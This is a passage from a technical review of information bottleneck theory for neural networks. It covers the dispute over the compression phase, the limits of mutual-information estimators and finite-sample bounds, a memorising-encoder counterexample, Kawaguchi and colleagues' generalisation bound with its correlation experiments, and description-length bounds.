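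Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, point out that binning also limits the mutual information estimate to d log m for d neurons with m bins each. For a two-neuron layer with 30 bins per neuron, the limit is 9.8 bits, so if the input has 12 bits, the layer looks compressed before training starts. Wide layers have the opposite problem. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted the activations of an MNIST network into only two bins per neuron, and the estimate still stayed near its maximum, the logarithm of the number of images (10,000), in every layer throughout training.

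### The dispute over the compression phase

The plots that started the dispute came from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their networks had tanh neurons in layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and classified 12-bit inputs into two classes. They trained 50 networks from random starts, sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins, and computed both mutual informations over all 4,096 possible inputs. They knew the whole distribution, so their estimates had no sampling error, and I(Z;Y) reflected performance on unseen inputs too.

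Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that I(Z;Y) rose for the first few hundred passes through the training data and that I(X;Z) fell over the thousands that followed. They attributed this fall, which they called compression, to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting. But they also attributed overfitting largely to compression when the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs. In that case, the layers lost much of their information about the label during the compression phase.

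Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) and reproduced the two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins up to the largest activation, I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks on MNIST, measured with a kernel density estimator, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU. Training on the full dataset at each step produced about as much compression as before, so the randomness of sampling batches was not the main cause of compression.

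Two further results from Saxe and colleagues matter more for claims about deployment. In one experiment, part of the input was irrelevant to the task. During training, the hidden layer's information about that part fell while its total information about the input rose, so I(X;Z) can rise even as a network discards irrelevant information. They also describe linear networks that compute the same function but have different mutual information when noise is added to measure it. These networks make the same errors on every dataset, so differences in the measured I(X;Z) cannot explain how well they generalise.

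Lorenzen and colleagues recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied to Saxe and colleagues on ICLR's public review forum under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They presented a ReLU network that did compress and said that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. Chelombiev and colleagues (*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) later used bins that adapt to the activations. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, and the average over 50 random starts showed no clear phases.

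Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement. On MNIST, networks made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimator for these networks has a proved error bound that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For an error of about 0.8 nats, the theorem requires 4 billion samples. The team used 4 million after checking that more did not change the estimates, so the proof does not cover the values they plotted.

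With noise of 0.005, the tanh network from 2017 did compress, because inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters that the noise blurred together. With noise of 0.01, the compression was very mild. The test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes, while two layers were still compressing. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal removed the compression. The network trained with this penalty showed no rise in test loss and reached 98% accuracy instead of 97%. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that compression and generalisation may not be causally related. One pair of networks is too little evidence for a stronger conclusion about causation, but it does show that generalisation does not require compression.

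Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so that counting over the whole dataset gave the exact mutual information for that dataset. On the 2017 task, tanh networks compressed in the last hidden layer and the output layer, and ReLU networks only in the output layer. On MNIST, a ReLU network with a two-neuron layer showed small compression phases and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks passed 95%, and nearly all their layers stayed at the maximum possible information. The choice of bins therefore did not create all of the compression. But whether compression appears depends on the activation function and the width of the layers, and networks can be accurate without it. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, adds that invertible networks keep all the information about their input by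 design and still perform very well.

### Replacing mutual information with synergy

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* responds to these problems by changing what is to be small. It uses synergy, the information that several features provide only in combination. If a target is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, each bit alone has no information about it and the two together have 1 bit. The new complexity term is

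(1/2N) Σ [I(Xⁱ;Q) + I(X⁻ⁱ;Q)]

where N is the number of input features, Xⁱ is one feature, X⁻ⁱ is all the others, and Q is a version of the network's output that gives more weight to correct predictions. The term is small when the output depends on features mainly in combination.

In a repeat of the comparison by Saxe and colleagues, this term fell during training for all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, while the binned I(X;Z) fell only for tanh. The new term is also finite in most cases where I(X;Z) is infinite. It describes inputs and outputs, so each training run gives one curve instead of one per layer. The main experiments still use binning, although an appendix repeats them with another estimator.

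By a known theorem, the new objective is at least as large as the old one if the network's output equals the label on all the training data. Training maximises both, so a high value of the new objective doesn't imply a high value of the old one. Under the same assumption, Q also equals the label, so the complexity term depends only on the data. In the four-example training set, this term is 2/3 of a bit both for a network that copies the first bit and for one that compares the other two, although the second network is wrong on every unseen input. A fall in the term during training may be informative about learning, but its final value cannot distinguish between networks that fit the training set perfectly.

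### When the label is a function of the input

Classification causes problems that even a perfect estimator would not remove. Kolchinsky and colleagues identify three that arise when Y is a function of X. First, varying β does not trace out the information curve. Second, trivial codes lie at every point on the curve, as the earlier example showed. Third, a layer of a deep network cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer lost, so if the final error is low, every hidden layer must hold nearly all H(Y) bits about the label. The layers can then differ only in how much else they keep, which counts against Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's suggestion that early layers favour prediction and later ones favour compression.

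These problems persist approximately when the label is almost a function of the input. If the departure has size ε, the layers can trade away prediction at most on the order of −ε log ε. For ε = 0.01, that expression is 0.07 bits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby added noise to their labels, but so little that the input still determined about 0.99 bits of the label's roughly 1 bit, so accurate networks on that task had almost no prediction to trade.

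Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated all three problems on MNIST, using networks trained to predict the digit while penalising a kernel-based estimate of I(X;Z). Because the ten digits are equally common, the corner of the information curve is at 3.3 bits on both axes. The usual objective misses the points between the empty code and that corner. An alternative that squares the compression term can reach them, though trivial codes are still among its solutions. If a developer varies β on data like these and gets a smooth curve, the intermediate points probably come from loose bounds or incomplete optimisation.

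### Finite-sample bounds and their constants

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, proved how far the plug-in estimates can be from the true values when X and Y are discrete. For an encoder fixed before the sample, with K possible codes and n examples, the error in I(Z;Y) is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

(3K + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n) + [(|Y| + 1)(K + 1) − 4] / n

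This bound is better than the K|Y|/√n form that Tishby and Zaslavsky quoted because the number of labels affects only the second, much smaller term, but the margin is still large. With 60,000 examples, ten labels, ten codes and δ = 0.05, it is 2.13 nats. Ten equally common labels have an entropy of 2.30 nats, so the bound is almost uninformative, and with eleven codes it is vacuous. Reducing the margin to 0.1 nats for ten codes would take about 74 million examples.

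If the sample also determines the encoder, the margin in the theorem's simplest form grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. In a sharper form, the margin depends on how much the code varies from input to input. The 2017 task has 4,096 possible inputs, so 60,000 examples provide about 15 for each. For a two-valued code that splits the inputs evenly, the sharper margin is about 1.4 nats even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, which is twice the most information a yes-or-no label can hold.

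Vera and colleagues proved a related result in 2018 for the generalisation gap itself, with cross-entropy as the loss. Its leading term has the form

A √I(X;Z) ln n / √n

so a smaller I(X;Z) does tighten the bound. The difficulty is the constant A, which is larger than 1/p(x_min), where p(x_min) is the probability of the rarest input. If the 4,096 inputs are equally likely, A is above 4,096. With I(X;Z) at 1 nat, bringing the leading term below 1 nat would then take about 9 billion examples.

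No image dataset could meet this requirement. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. If all of them are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−236, so A is at least 10^236 and n would have to exceed its square. If only the n images in the dataset are counted, each has probability 1/n and A is at least n. The leading term then grows like √n ln n as data are added, and the bound no longer covers unseen images. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, cite a demonstration by Rodríguez Gálvez that the constants in both sets of results are too large for image classification. Later bounds, such as those in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), avoid some of these factors but still scale with the information in hidden layers. Evaluating one for a deterministic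 network therefore requires first choosing a way to make that information finite.

### A limit on every lower bound

An upper bound on I(X;Z) is enough to certify that a code is small. Certifying that a code has kept a lot of information, or that I(X;Z) has fallen from a high value, also requires a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such lower bounds cannot be large. Consider any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With probability at least 96%, the number it returns is no more than

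2 ln N + 5 nats

With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, such a method can certify at most 27 nats, or 39 bits, however high the true mutual information is. It therefore could not certify that training had reduced I(X;Z) from 100 bits to 50. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit as a required sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

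The reason is a version of the birthday problem. A sample of 60,000 draws with no repeats could come from a variable with infinitely many values or from one with only a few billion. A variable with 3.6 billion equally likely values has an entropy of 22 nats, so its mutual information with any other variable is at most 22 nats. A method that is safe for every distribution has to allow for this case.

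The limit covers estimators that train a second network to find the best lower bound, such as the popular MINE. Its inventors claimed that a moderate sample guarantees accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality. They suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two estimated entropies. This gave realistic values for large mutual informations in their experiments, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The limit is harmless for I(Z;Y) with ten classes, since the true value is at most 3.3 bits. It matters for I(X;Z), and for I(Z;Y) when the target is an image or a long text.

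### What a measurement report must state

A reported value of I(X;Z) means little unless readers know which estimator was used and in which direction it errs. They also need to know the bin width or noise level, and whether the noise is present when the network runs or only during measurement. Results at several bin widths are much more informative than results at one. Lorenzen and colleagues measured the same ReLU networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins. With 30 bins, the estimated information about the label was higher in a later layer than in an earlier one, which violates the data processing inequality.

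The description should also state how many examples were in the sample, whether they were the whole population or drawn from it, and whether the network had trained on them. For the main 2017 plots, it would say that each neuron's activation was divided into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, for measurement only, and that the sample was all 4,096 inputs, 85% of which were in the training set.

A plug-in estimate of I(Z;Y) from held-out data can be high even when the decoder fails, because mutual information does not depend on which code stands for which label. For the code that compares the second and third bits, the estimate from the four unseen inputs alone is 1 bit, a perfect score, although the decoder from training gets all four wrong. The held-out value of I(Z;Y) should therefore come from the log-probabilities of the decoder to be deployed, without refitting it to the held-out data.

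## Bounding the error when the encoder is learned from the same data

A developer with perfect estimates of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) would still need a theorem to bound the error. Such theorems exist for an encoder fixed before the training set is drawn, but nearly all neural networks learn both the encoder and the decoder from the same training set. In that case, a small I(X;Z) does not bound the error by itself, and any bound needs a further term for how much the encoder depends on the training set.

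### Low entropy with a fixed encoder

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues worked out how many examples a learner needs when its input has low entropy. The input can be the output Z of a fixed encoder, in which case H(Z) takes the place of H(X). For yes-or-no labels and any learning algorithm, they proved that the gap in the error rate stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

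(2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Removing bits therefore reduces the required number of examples exponentially, as people had hoped compression would. But ε is also in the exponent, so for an entropy of 1 bit and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^20 examples. An input with only two possible values also has at most 1 bit of entropy, yet about 250 examples are enough for the same gap with 95% confidence.

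The two figures differ so much because entropy is an average. An input with 1 bit of entropy can have an enormous number of possible values if most of them are rare. The proof discards every value with a probability below 2^(−H(X)/ε). These values make up at most a fraction ε of draws, because each takes more than H(X)/ε bits to describe and the average is only H(X). At most 2^(H(X)/ε) values remain, and the bound must cover every way of labelling them. The 6 comes from splitting ε among several steps.

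Tishby suggested in 2018 that only about 2^H(X) values matter, with no ε in the exponent, because a variable with H(X) bits of entropy compresses to H(X) bits. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that this is true of the average code length, or of long blocks of inputs compressed together, but a bound that holds with high probability has to cover single inputs that take far more bits than the average. The problem remains even if each input consists of many nearly independent parts, such as the patches of an image. For example, a string of about a billion independent bits, each with a one-in-a-billion probability of being 1, has an entropy of about 31 bits. But a single string drawn this way takes 1 or 2 bits to describe in 37% of cases, 31 bits in another 37%, and more than 60 in the rest.

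A heavy-tailed example shows that ε has to be in the exponent. One input has probability 1 − ε, and M other inputs share the remaining ε equally. If H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, then

M = 2^((H(X) − H(ε))/ε)

With H(X) = 1 bit and ε = 0.01, H(ε) is 0.08 and M is about 2^92, or 5 × 10^27. (Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues print 2^94, but their formula gives 2^92.) A classifier that has learned only the label of the common input is wrong at most 1% of the time. Guaranteeing an error below 0.5%, whatever the other labels are, requires training data that includes half of the rare inputs. Only one draw in a hundred is a rare input, so collecting that many takes about 2^98 draws.

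At ε = 0.1 the same construction has only about 40 rare inputs, while the upper bound requires 10^20 examples. The factor of 6 in the exponent leaves a large gap between the number of examples known to be sufficient and the number known to be necessary. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest that even a loose bound can help to compare two problems that differ only in entropy, which works if the bound is equally loose for both.

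### An encoder that memorises the labels

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also constructed an encoder for which no bound of this type can hold. For example, suppose the inputs are strings of 100 fair bits, half of all strings have the label 1, and the training set has 50,000 examples, half with each label.

1. The encoder stores a list of the 25,000 training inputs with the label 1. It outputs 1 for an input on the list and 0 for any other input.
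2. On the training set, Z is therefore identical to the label. I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are both 1 bit and the superfluous information is zero, so Z is sufficient and minimal on the sample.
3. The decoder copies Z and makes no training errors.
4. A new input is almost never on the list. The model outputs 0 for practically all new inputs and is wrong on half of them, the same as guessing.

The generalisation gap is 0.5. A more accurate estimate of I(X;Z) would not have revealed the problem. Over all possible inputs, Z is almost always 0, so the true I(X;Z) is close to zero, even smaller than the 1 bit on the sample.

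With a fixed two-valued code there are only four possible decoders, and a few hundred examples are enough to tell good ones from bad ones. An unrestricted encoder can output any pattern of labels on any set of distinct inputs, so the combined model can fit anything. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that compressing the input cannot explain why networks that learn their own features generalise, unless some further constraint applies to the encoder. (The bounds of Shamir and of Vera do cover learned encoders, but only by requiring enough data to see almost every possible input.)

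A theorem cannot leave out memorising encoders, even if a real network might be unable to implement this particular one, because Achille and Soatto's CIFAR-10 experiments showed that networks can memorise random labels. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning the features without labels, since the memorising encoder needs labels. But an encoder trained without labels on the same inputs would still depend on the sample, and they leave analysing that case to future work.

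### Limiting what the model retains of its training set

The memorising encoder contains a list of 25,000 training inputs. I(X;Z) does not reflect this, but the mutual information between the trained model and its training set does. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used this second quantity to bound the generalisation gap for any learning algorithm.

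Suppose someone evaluates each trained model on an unrelated sample from the same distribution. On average, its loss there equals its expected loss on new data. The generalisation gap is therefore the difference between the loss on an unrelated sample and the loss on the model's own sample. If the model and its own sample are nearly independent, these two losses can't differ much. With S for the training set, W for the trained weights and n for the number of examples, the result is

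average gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n)

where σ describes how widely the loss varies. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2 and the limit becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)), with the information in nats. If the weights contain 1,000 nats about 50,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.1. If they contain all the labels of a ten-class problem, at 2.3 nats each, the limit is 1.07, which is vacuous.

This bound holds only on average over training sets, and the version that holds with high probability is much more expensive. For a gap below α with probability 1 − δ and a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires

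n = (2/α²) × (I(S;W)/δ + ln(2/δ))

With I(S;W) = 1,000 nats, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 4 million examples, 80 times as many as for the average error. The increase comes mainly from dividing I(S;W) by δ, whereas most bounds depend on δ only through its logarithm.

Some training methods keep I(S;W) small by design. The Gibbs algorithm draws a model w with probability proportional to Q(w) exp(−κL(w)), where Q is a distribution fixed in advance, L is the training loss and κ sets how much the training loss counts. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky cite a limit of κ/(2n) on the average gap, which can be calculated without estimating mutual information. With κ = 1,000 and n = 50,000 training examples, the limit is 0.01. However, drawing exactly from this distribution is impractical for a large network.

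### A bound with both kinds of information

Xu and Raginsky's bound treats the model as a whole and has no term for the representation, so it neither supports nor undermines the information bottleneck. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues split the model into an encoder and a decoder. Their bound grows with the encoder's dependence on the training set, and they use the bottleneck to limit what the decoder can do.

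Their starting point was a conjecture by Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby (2019), according to which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / (2n))

The proof was incomplete and assumed that the encoder was independent of the training set. When the encoder is learned, the memorising encoder is a counterexample to the conjecture. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the conjectured bound on the gap is below 0.01, but the actual gap is 0.5.

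Theorem 1 of Kawaguchi and colleagues covers a fixed encoder. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ G₃ √((I(X;Z|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n) + G₁/√n

where the information is in bits and the three G factors grow at most logarithmically with n. Information now enters the square root directly instead of as a power of 2, and the superfluous information has replaced I(X;Z). For ten equally common classes, that replacement saves at most 3.3 bits.

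The theorem applies when a developer freezes an existing encoder and trains only the last layers, using data that played no part in training the encoder. The last condition is easy to violate with an encoder pretrained on large amounts of web data, which may include the developer's examples.

Theorem 2 covers an encoder learned from the training set. The main quantity under the square root becomes

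I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S)

The second term, encoder complexity, is the mutual information between the learned encoder and the training set. It is zero if training gives the same encoder whatever the data. If training only chooses which of three input bits to keep, it is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For the memorising encoder it is about 2.1 million bits, because anyone who has the encoder can read off the list of 25,000 inputs. The leading term of the bound is then about 5.4, which is vacuous. This is appropriate because the model has a gap of 0.5 even though it keeps almost no superfluous information.

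The two terms in the sum average over different sources of randomness. I(X;Z|Y) averages over new inputs to the one encoder that training produced. I(encoder;S) averages over all the training sets that might have been drawn, so a developer cannot compute it from a single run.

Leaving out the G factors, the leading term is √(bits × ln 2 / n). With 50,000 examples it takes these values, shown next to those of the conjectured formula:

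| Total bits | Conjectured formula | Leading term of the new bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.017 |
| 720 | above 10^100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | larger still | 3.7 |

The leading term stays under 0.1 only if the superfluous information and the encoder's information about the training set total less than about 720 bits. The term reaches 1 when they total about 72,000 bits, or 1.44 bits per training example.

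Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. The result is an upper bound, so a network with a large value of the sum may still have a small generalisation gap.

### How the proof works

For a fixed encoder, the proof separates typical codes from rare ones. Within each class, a code is typical if its probability is not much less than 2^(−H), where H is the entropy of the codes in that class. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so each class has at most about 2^H typical codes. For an encoder without noise, the average of H over the classes is I(X;Z|Y).

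A new input has a rare code with probability at most about 1/√n, so rare codes contribute little to the gap. For the typical codes, the proof compares each code's frequency in the training set with its frequency in the whole distribution. These differences are on the order of √(log N / n), where N is the number of typical codes. The bound improves on the conjecture because the logarithm turns 2^I(X;Z|Y) into I(X;Z|Y).

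For a learned encoder, the proof starts with a list, fixed before the training set is drawn, that very likely contains the encoder training will produce. The list has roughly 2^I(encoder;S) entries if training is deterministic. The proof applies Theorem 1 to every encoder on the list, with a correspondingly smaller probability of failure for each, which adds the logarithm of the list's length under the square root. The limit in the three-bit example rose for the same reason when the learner could choose which bit to keep.

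The argument works for every layer, with the layers up to that point as the encoder and the rest as the decoder. The final bound uses the layer that gives the smallest value. Later layers hold less information about the input, but an encoder that includes them has more weights and depends more on the training set. At the output layer there is no decoder, and the result is a bound like Xu and Raginsky's.

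### Factors outside the leading term

Theorem 1 also covers the heavy-tailed example of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, in which guaranteeing less than 0.5% error requires about 2^98 draws. So the G factors must be enormous in some cases, even though they hardly change as n grows.

G₃ is the most important of them. It is the sum, over the typical codes in a class, of the decoder's loss on each code times the square root of the code's probability, multiplied by √(2|Y|), where |Y| is the number of classes. Suppose there are ten classes, each with 2^10 equally likely codes, and the decoder is wrong on 5% of them. G₃ is then about 7, and with 50,000 examples the first term of the bound rises from 0.012 to 0.08. With 2^20 codes per class, G₃ is about 230 and the same term is 3.8. If no two classes share a code, I(X;Z) is 3.3 bits higher than I(X;Z|Y), and the conjectured formula gives 0.32 and 10.2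 respectively. Both limits grow more than thirtyfold when the codes gain ten bits, so G₃ reintroduces the exponential dependence.

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays moderate if a small number of codes account for nearly all of the loss and the contributions of the rest fall off exponentially. This may be true of a well-trained classifier. But checking it requires knowing the decoder's loss on codes from the whole distribution, including those that never occurred in training, and that is the loss the bound was meant to limit.

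G₂ contains two entropies that matter for noisy methods. One is H(Z|X,Y), the noise in the code, and the other is H(encoder|S), the randomness of training. Both are zero for a deterministic network trained with a fixed random seed. In general, they combine with the main terms as follows:

I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y)

I(encoder;S) + H(encoder|S) = H(encoder)

Adding noise to a code lowers I(X;Z|Y) but raises H(Z|X,Y). Their sum is the entropy of the code given the label, H(Z|Y), which noise need not lower. VIB compresses by adding noise, so a low I(X;Z) in a VIB model does not by itself make this bound small. Randomness in training does not by itself make it small either, but it does help in Xu and Raginsky's bound, where the only information term is I(S;W).

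For deterministic networks with continuous inputs, where I(X;Z|Y) can be infinite, Kawaguchi and colleagues give a version of the bound that uses binned activations. This version adds 2C, where C is the most that rounding the activations can change the loss on any input. Wider bins lower the information but raise C, so one cannot shrink the bound at will through the choice of bins. The loss also has to change smoothly, because with the error rate as the loss, C is 1 if rounding changes whether even one possible input is classified correctly.

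### How large the encoder term gets

If training is deterministic and every training set leads to different weights, the training set can be determined from the encoder. I(encoder;S) then equals the entropy of the training set, which is n times the entropy H(X,Y) of one example. The n cancels in the leading term, leaving at least √(H(X,Y) ln 2) however much data there is. This exceeds 1 when an example has more than 1.44 bits of entropy, and photographs have far more.

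Yang and colleagues show that I(encoder;S) is also at most the average number of bits needed to store the encoder's parameters, under any code. At 32 bits per weight, 720 bits can store only 22 weights, so a network needs a much shorter description than its raw weights.

*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, a 2025 paper, instead limits the information between parameters and dataset by how far training moves the parameters from their initial values. The standard calculation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the weights and gives the squared distance divided by 2s². If a million weights each move by 0.01 and s is also 0.01, the result is 500,000 nats, and the leading term with 50,000 examples is 3.2. If the weights move a tenth as far, the leading term falls to 0.32. This makes the approach more promising for light fine-tuning than for training from scratch.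 But noise in the weights also increases H(encoder|S), a term in the full form of Theorem 2.

Kawaguchi and colleagues published estimates for the best of their image classifiers, a 56-layer network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured five points in the network, from the input to the last hidden layer. The sum of I(X;Z|Y) and the encoder term is smallest just after the first convolution, where the two are about 17,800 and 3,700. If these are in bits, the leading term is about 1.0 before any of the G factors. At the last hidden layer, the encoder term alone is 5.8 million. The best value therefore comes from treating almost the whole network as the decoder, and compression in the deeper layers, the main subject of the bottleneck literature, has no effect on the bound.

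The estimates are rough. At the last hidden layer, the estimate of I(X;Z) is 373 higher than that of I(X;Z|Y), although the two quantities can differ by at most 3.3 bits with ten classes. Both figures come from upper bounds, and at least the one for I(X;Z) must be much too high. The team estimated the encoder term, which is an average over all possible training sets, from five training sets, using a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of trained weights.

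### Experiments on trained networks

Even when a bound is too large to limit the error, its main terms may still show which networks generalise better. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this by training many networks and correlating each measure with the gap between test and training loss.

In the first experiment, 216 small networks learned to sort points in a plane into five classes from 50 training points. During training, a constraint held one estimate of I(X;Z) near 1.5, about half its value without the constraint. If I(X;Z) determined generalisation, these networks should have had similar generalisation gaps. The team discarded 36 networks that fitted the training data badly. Across the rest, a second estimate of I(X;Z) had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with the gap, explaining 14% of its variance, and the combined measure had a correlation of 0.41, explaining 17%.

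The 0.41 correlation also depends on an adjustment that is not in the theorem. The estimated encoder term was so much larger than I(X;Z|Y) that their sum had a correlation of only 0.02. The correlation rose to 0.41 after the team rescaled the encoder term to have the same average as I(X;Z|Y). The table gives the Pearson correlations with and without rescaling for all the experiments.

| Networks | I(X;Z\|Y) alone | Encoder term alone | Sum as in the theorem | Sum after rescaling |
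|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane, I(X;Z) constrained | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest value over layers | 0.71 | 0.29 (whole network) | 0.85 | not reported |
| Points in a plane, binned, no bottleneck penalty | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Points in a plane, binned, with bottleneck penalty | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

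Combining the two terms usually helps, but rescaling improves the result on Fashion-MNIST and worsens it on MNIST, so someone with a new dataset would not know in advance whether to rescale. In the first experiment, the estimates of I(X;Z|Y) also used 500 points from the program that generated the data. With only the 50 training points, one estimator's correlation for I(X;Z|Y) alone dropped to 0.04, and the correlation for the rescaled sum reached 0.29.

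The CIFAR-10 result is the strongest. The team trained 540 networks with three architectures, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Taking the smallest value over layers, as in Theorem 2, the correlation was 0.71 for I(X;Z|Y) and 0.85 for the sum. The sum's advantage nearly disappears under rank correlation, which measures only whether two quantities put the networks in the same order. The sum reached 0.86 on this measure, and I(X;Z|Y) averaged over the layers reached 0.85 without the encoder term. With a different rule for setting the measurement noise, I(X;Z) alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, slightly above the best sum under that rule.

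Training loss predicted the generalisation gap about as well, with a correlation of −0.84. The 540 networks ranged from 54% to 100% accuracy on their training images, and a network that has barely fitted its training data is unlikely to have a large gap. The information measures may therefore largely reflect how far each network had fitted the data, which a developer can already see from the training loss.

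The last row of the table matters most to someone who trains with a bottleneck objective. The correlations were modest in networks trained without a bottleneck penalty and close to zero in networks trained with one. The experiment is small, but the pattern is familiar, because a measure that predicts an outcome often stops predicting it once people optimise the measure directly.

### Why a correlation is not a guarantee

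A correlation describes how a measure and the gap vary together across a group of networks. It stays the same if every gap is multiplied by ten, so even a perfect correlation does not bound the gap of any one network.

A line fitted to the 540 networks could be used to predict the gap of the next one. The published means, standard deviations and correlations imply that the gap in loss averaged about 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.37. With a correlation of 0.85, the standard deviation around the line is about 0.19, so a network with an average value of the measure could easily have a gap of 0.6 or 0.9. The prediction also assumes that the next network comes from the same mix of architectures, settings and data. Kawaguchi and colleagues noticed that their networks formed clusters, mostly by batch size and weight decay. A correlation across such clusters can be high even if the measure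 is a poor predictor of how the gap differs between two networks trained with the same settings.

Exceptions are the more serious problem for a safety claim. A memorising encoder is possible even if none of the 540 networks had one, and one exception among thousands of networks would hardly change the correlation. The bound includes the encoder term because a theorem has to allow for that case.

A small gap also does not guarantee a small error. Among the 540 networks, those with a larger gap in loss tended to make fewer test errors, with a correlation of −0.59. Choosing the network with the lowest value of the measure could therefore yield one of the less accurate ones.

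A much simpler guarantee is available for a single finished network. Xu and Raginsky quote the standard result for a model that is independent of its test sample. With 10,000 new examples from the training distribution, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Kawaguchi and colleagues had a test set of that size for every CIFAR-10 network. For any of these networks chosen without looking at its test results, those images give a far tighter bound on the error rate than the estimated information does.

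## Choosing another measure of compression

A memorising encoder can have a very low I(X;Z), and the encoder-complexity term that corrects for this is hard to estimate, so researchers have proposed keeping other quantities small instead. The memorising encoder from the previous section, which outputs 1 only for the 25,000 training inputs on its list, is a useful test of these quantities.

### Describing the codes of two samples together

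Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, bound the generalisation gap by the description length of the representations. Their argument imagines a second sample, called the ghost sample, with as many examples as the training set and from the same distribution. The trained encoder turns the inputs of both samples into codes. For a distribution Q over such lists of 2n codes, they define

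MDL(Q) = E[KL(P(codes of both samples | inputs, encoder) ‖ Q)]

For an encoder without noise, the KL divergence is the number of bits needed to write down all the codes using Q. The average is over training sets, ghost samples and trained encoders.

Q must be symmetric: swapping the codes of two examples with the same label must leave the probability unchanged. Q may therefore depend on the labels but not on which examples were in the training set. If an encoder always outputs the correct label, Q can put all its probability on "code equals label", and MDL(Q) is 0. The two samples contain about 50,000 examples with the label 1. The memorising encoder gives the code 1 to the half that were in the training set and the code 0 to the other half. A symmetric Q must give every arrangement of these codes the same probability, and there are about 2^50,000 arrangements. MDL(Q) is therefore at least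 about 50,000 bits, or 1 bit per training example, although I(X;Z) is close to zero.

The bound of 2024 limits the average gap to about

√((2 MDL(Q) + C + 2) / n)

where C is the number of classes. (The introduction of that paper prints a factor of 2 in front, which the authors leave out when they quote the bound a year later.) The later paper, by Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, replaces this with

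E[D(ghost error, training error)] ≤ (MDL(Q) + log n) / n + r

D(a, b) = 2h((a + b)/2) − h(a) − h(b)

Here h(a) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability a, and r corrects for the two samples having slightly different class frequencies. D(a, b) is at least (a − b)², which gives a square-root bound like the earlier one. But D(a, 0) is at least a, so when the training error is zero the gap is at most about MDL(Q)/n.

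The improvement at zero training error arises because a random split is unlikely to put all of a model's mistakes in the ghost half. If the model makes 20 mistakes on the pooled examples, the probability is about 2^−20, or one in a million. An encoder that takes B bits to describe is one of roughly 2^B candidates, so chance can explain about B mistakes all landing in the ghost half, but not many more. If the model also makes training errors, the mistakes only have to split unevenly, which is much more likely, so the square root returns to the bound.

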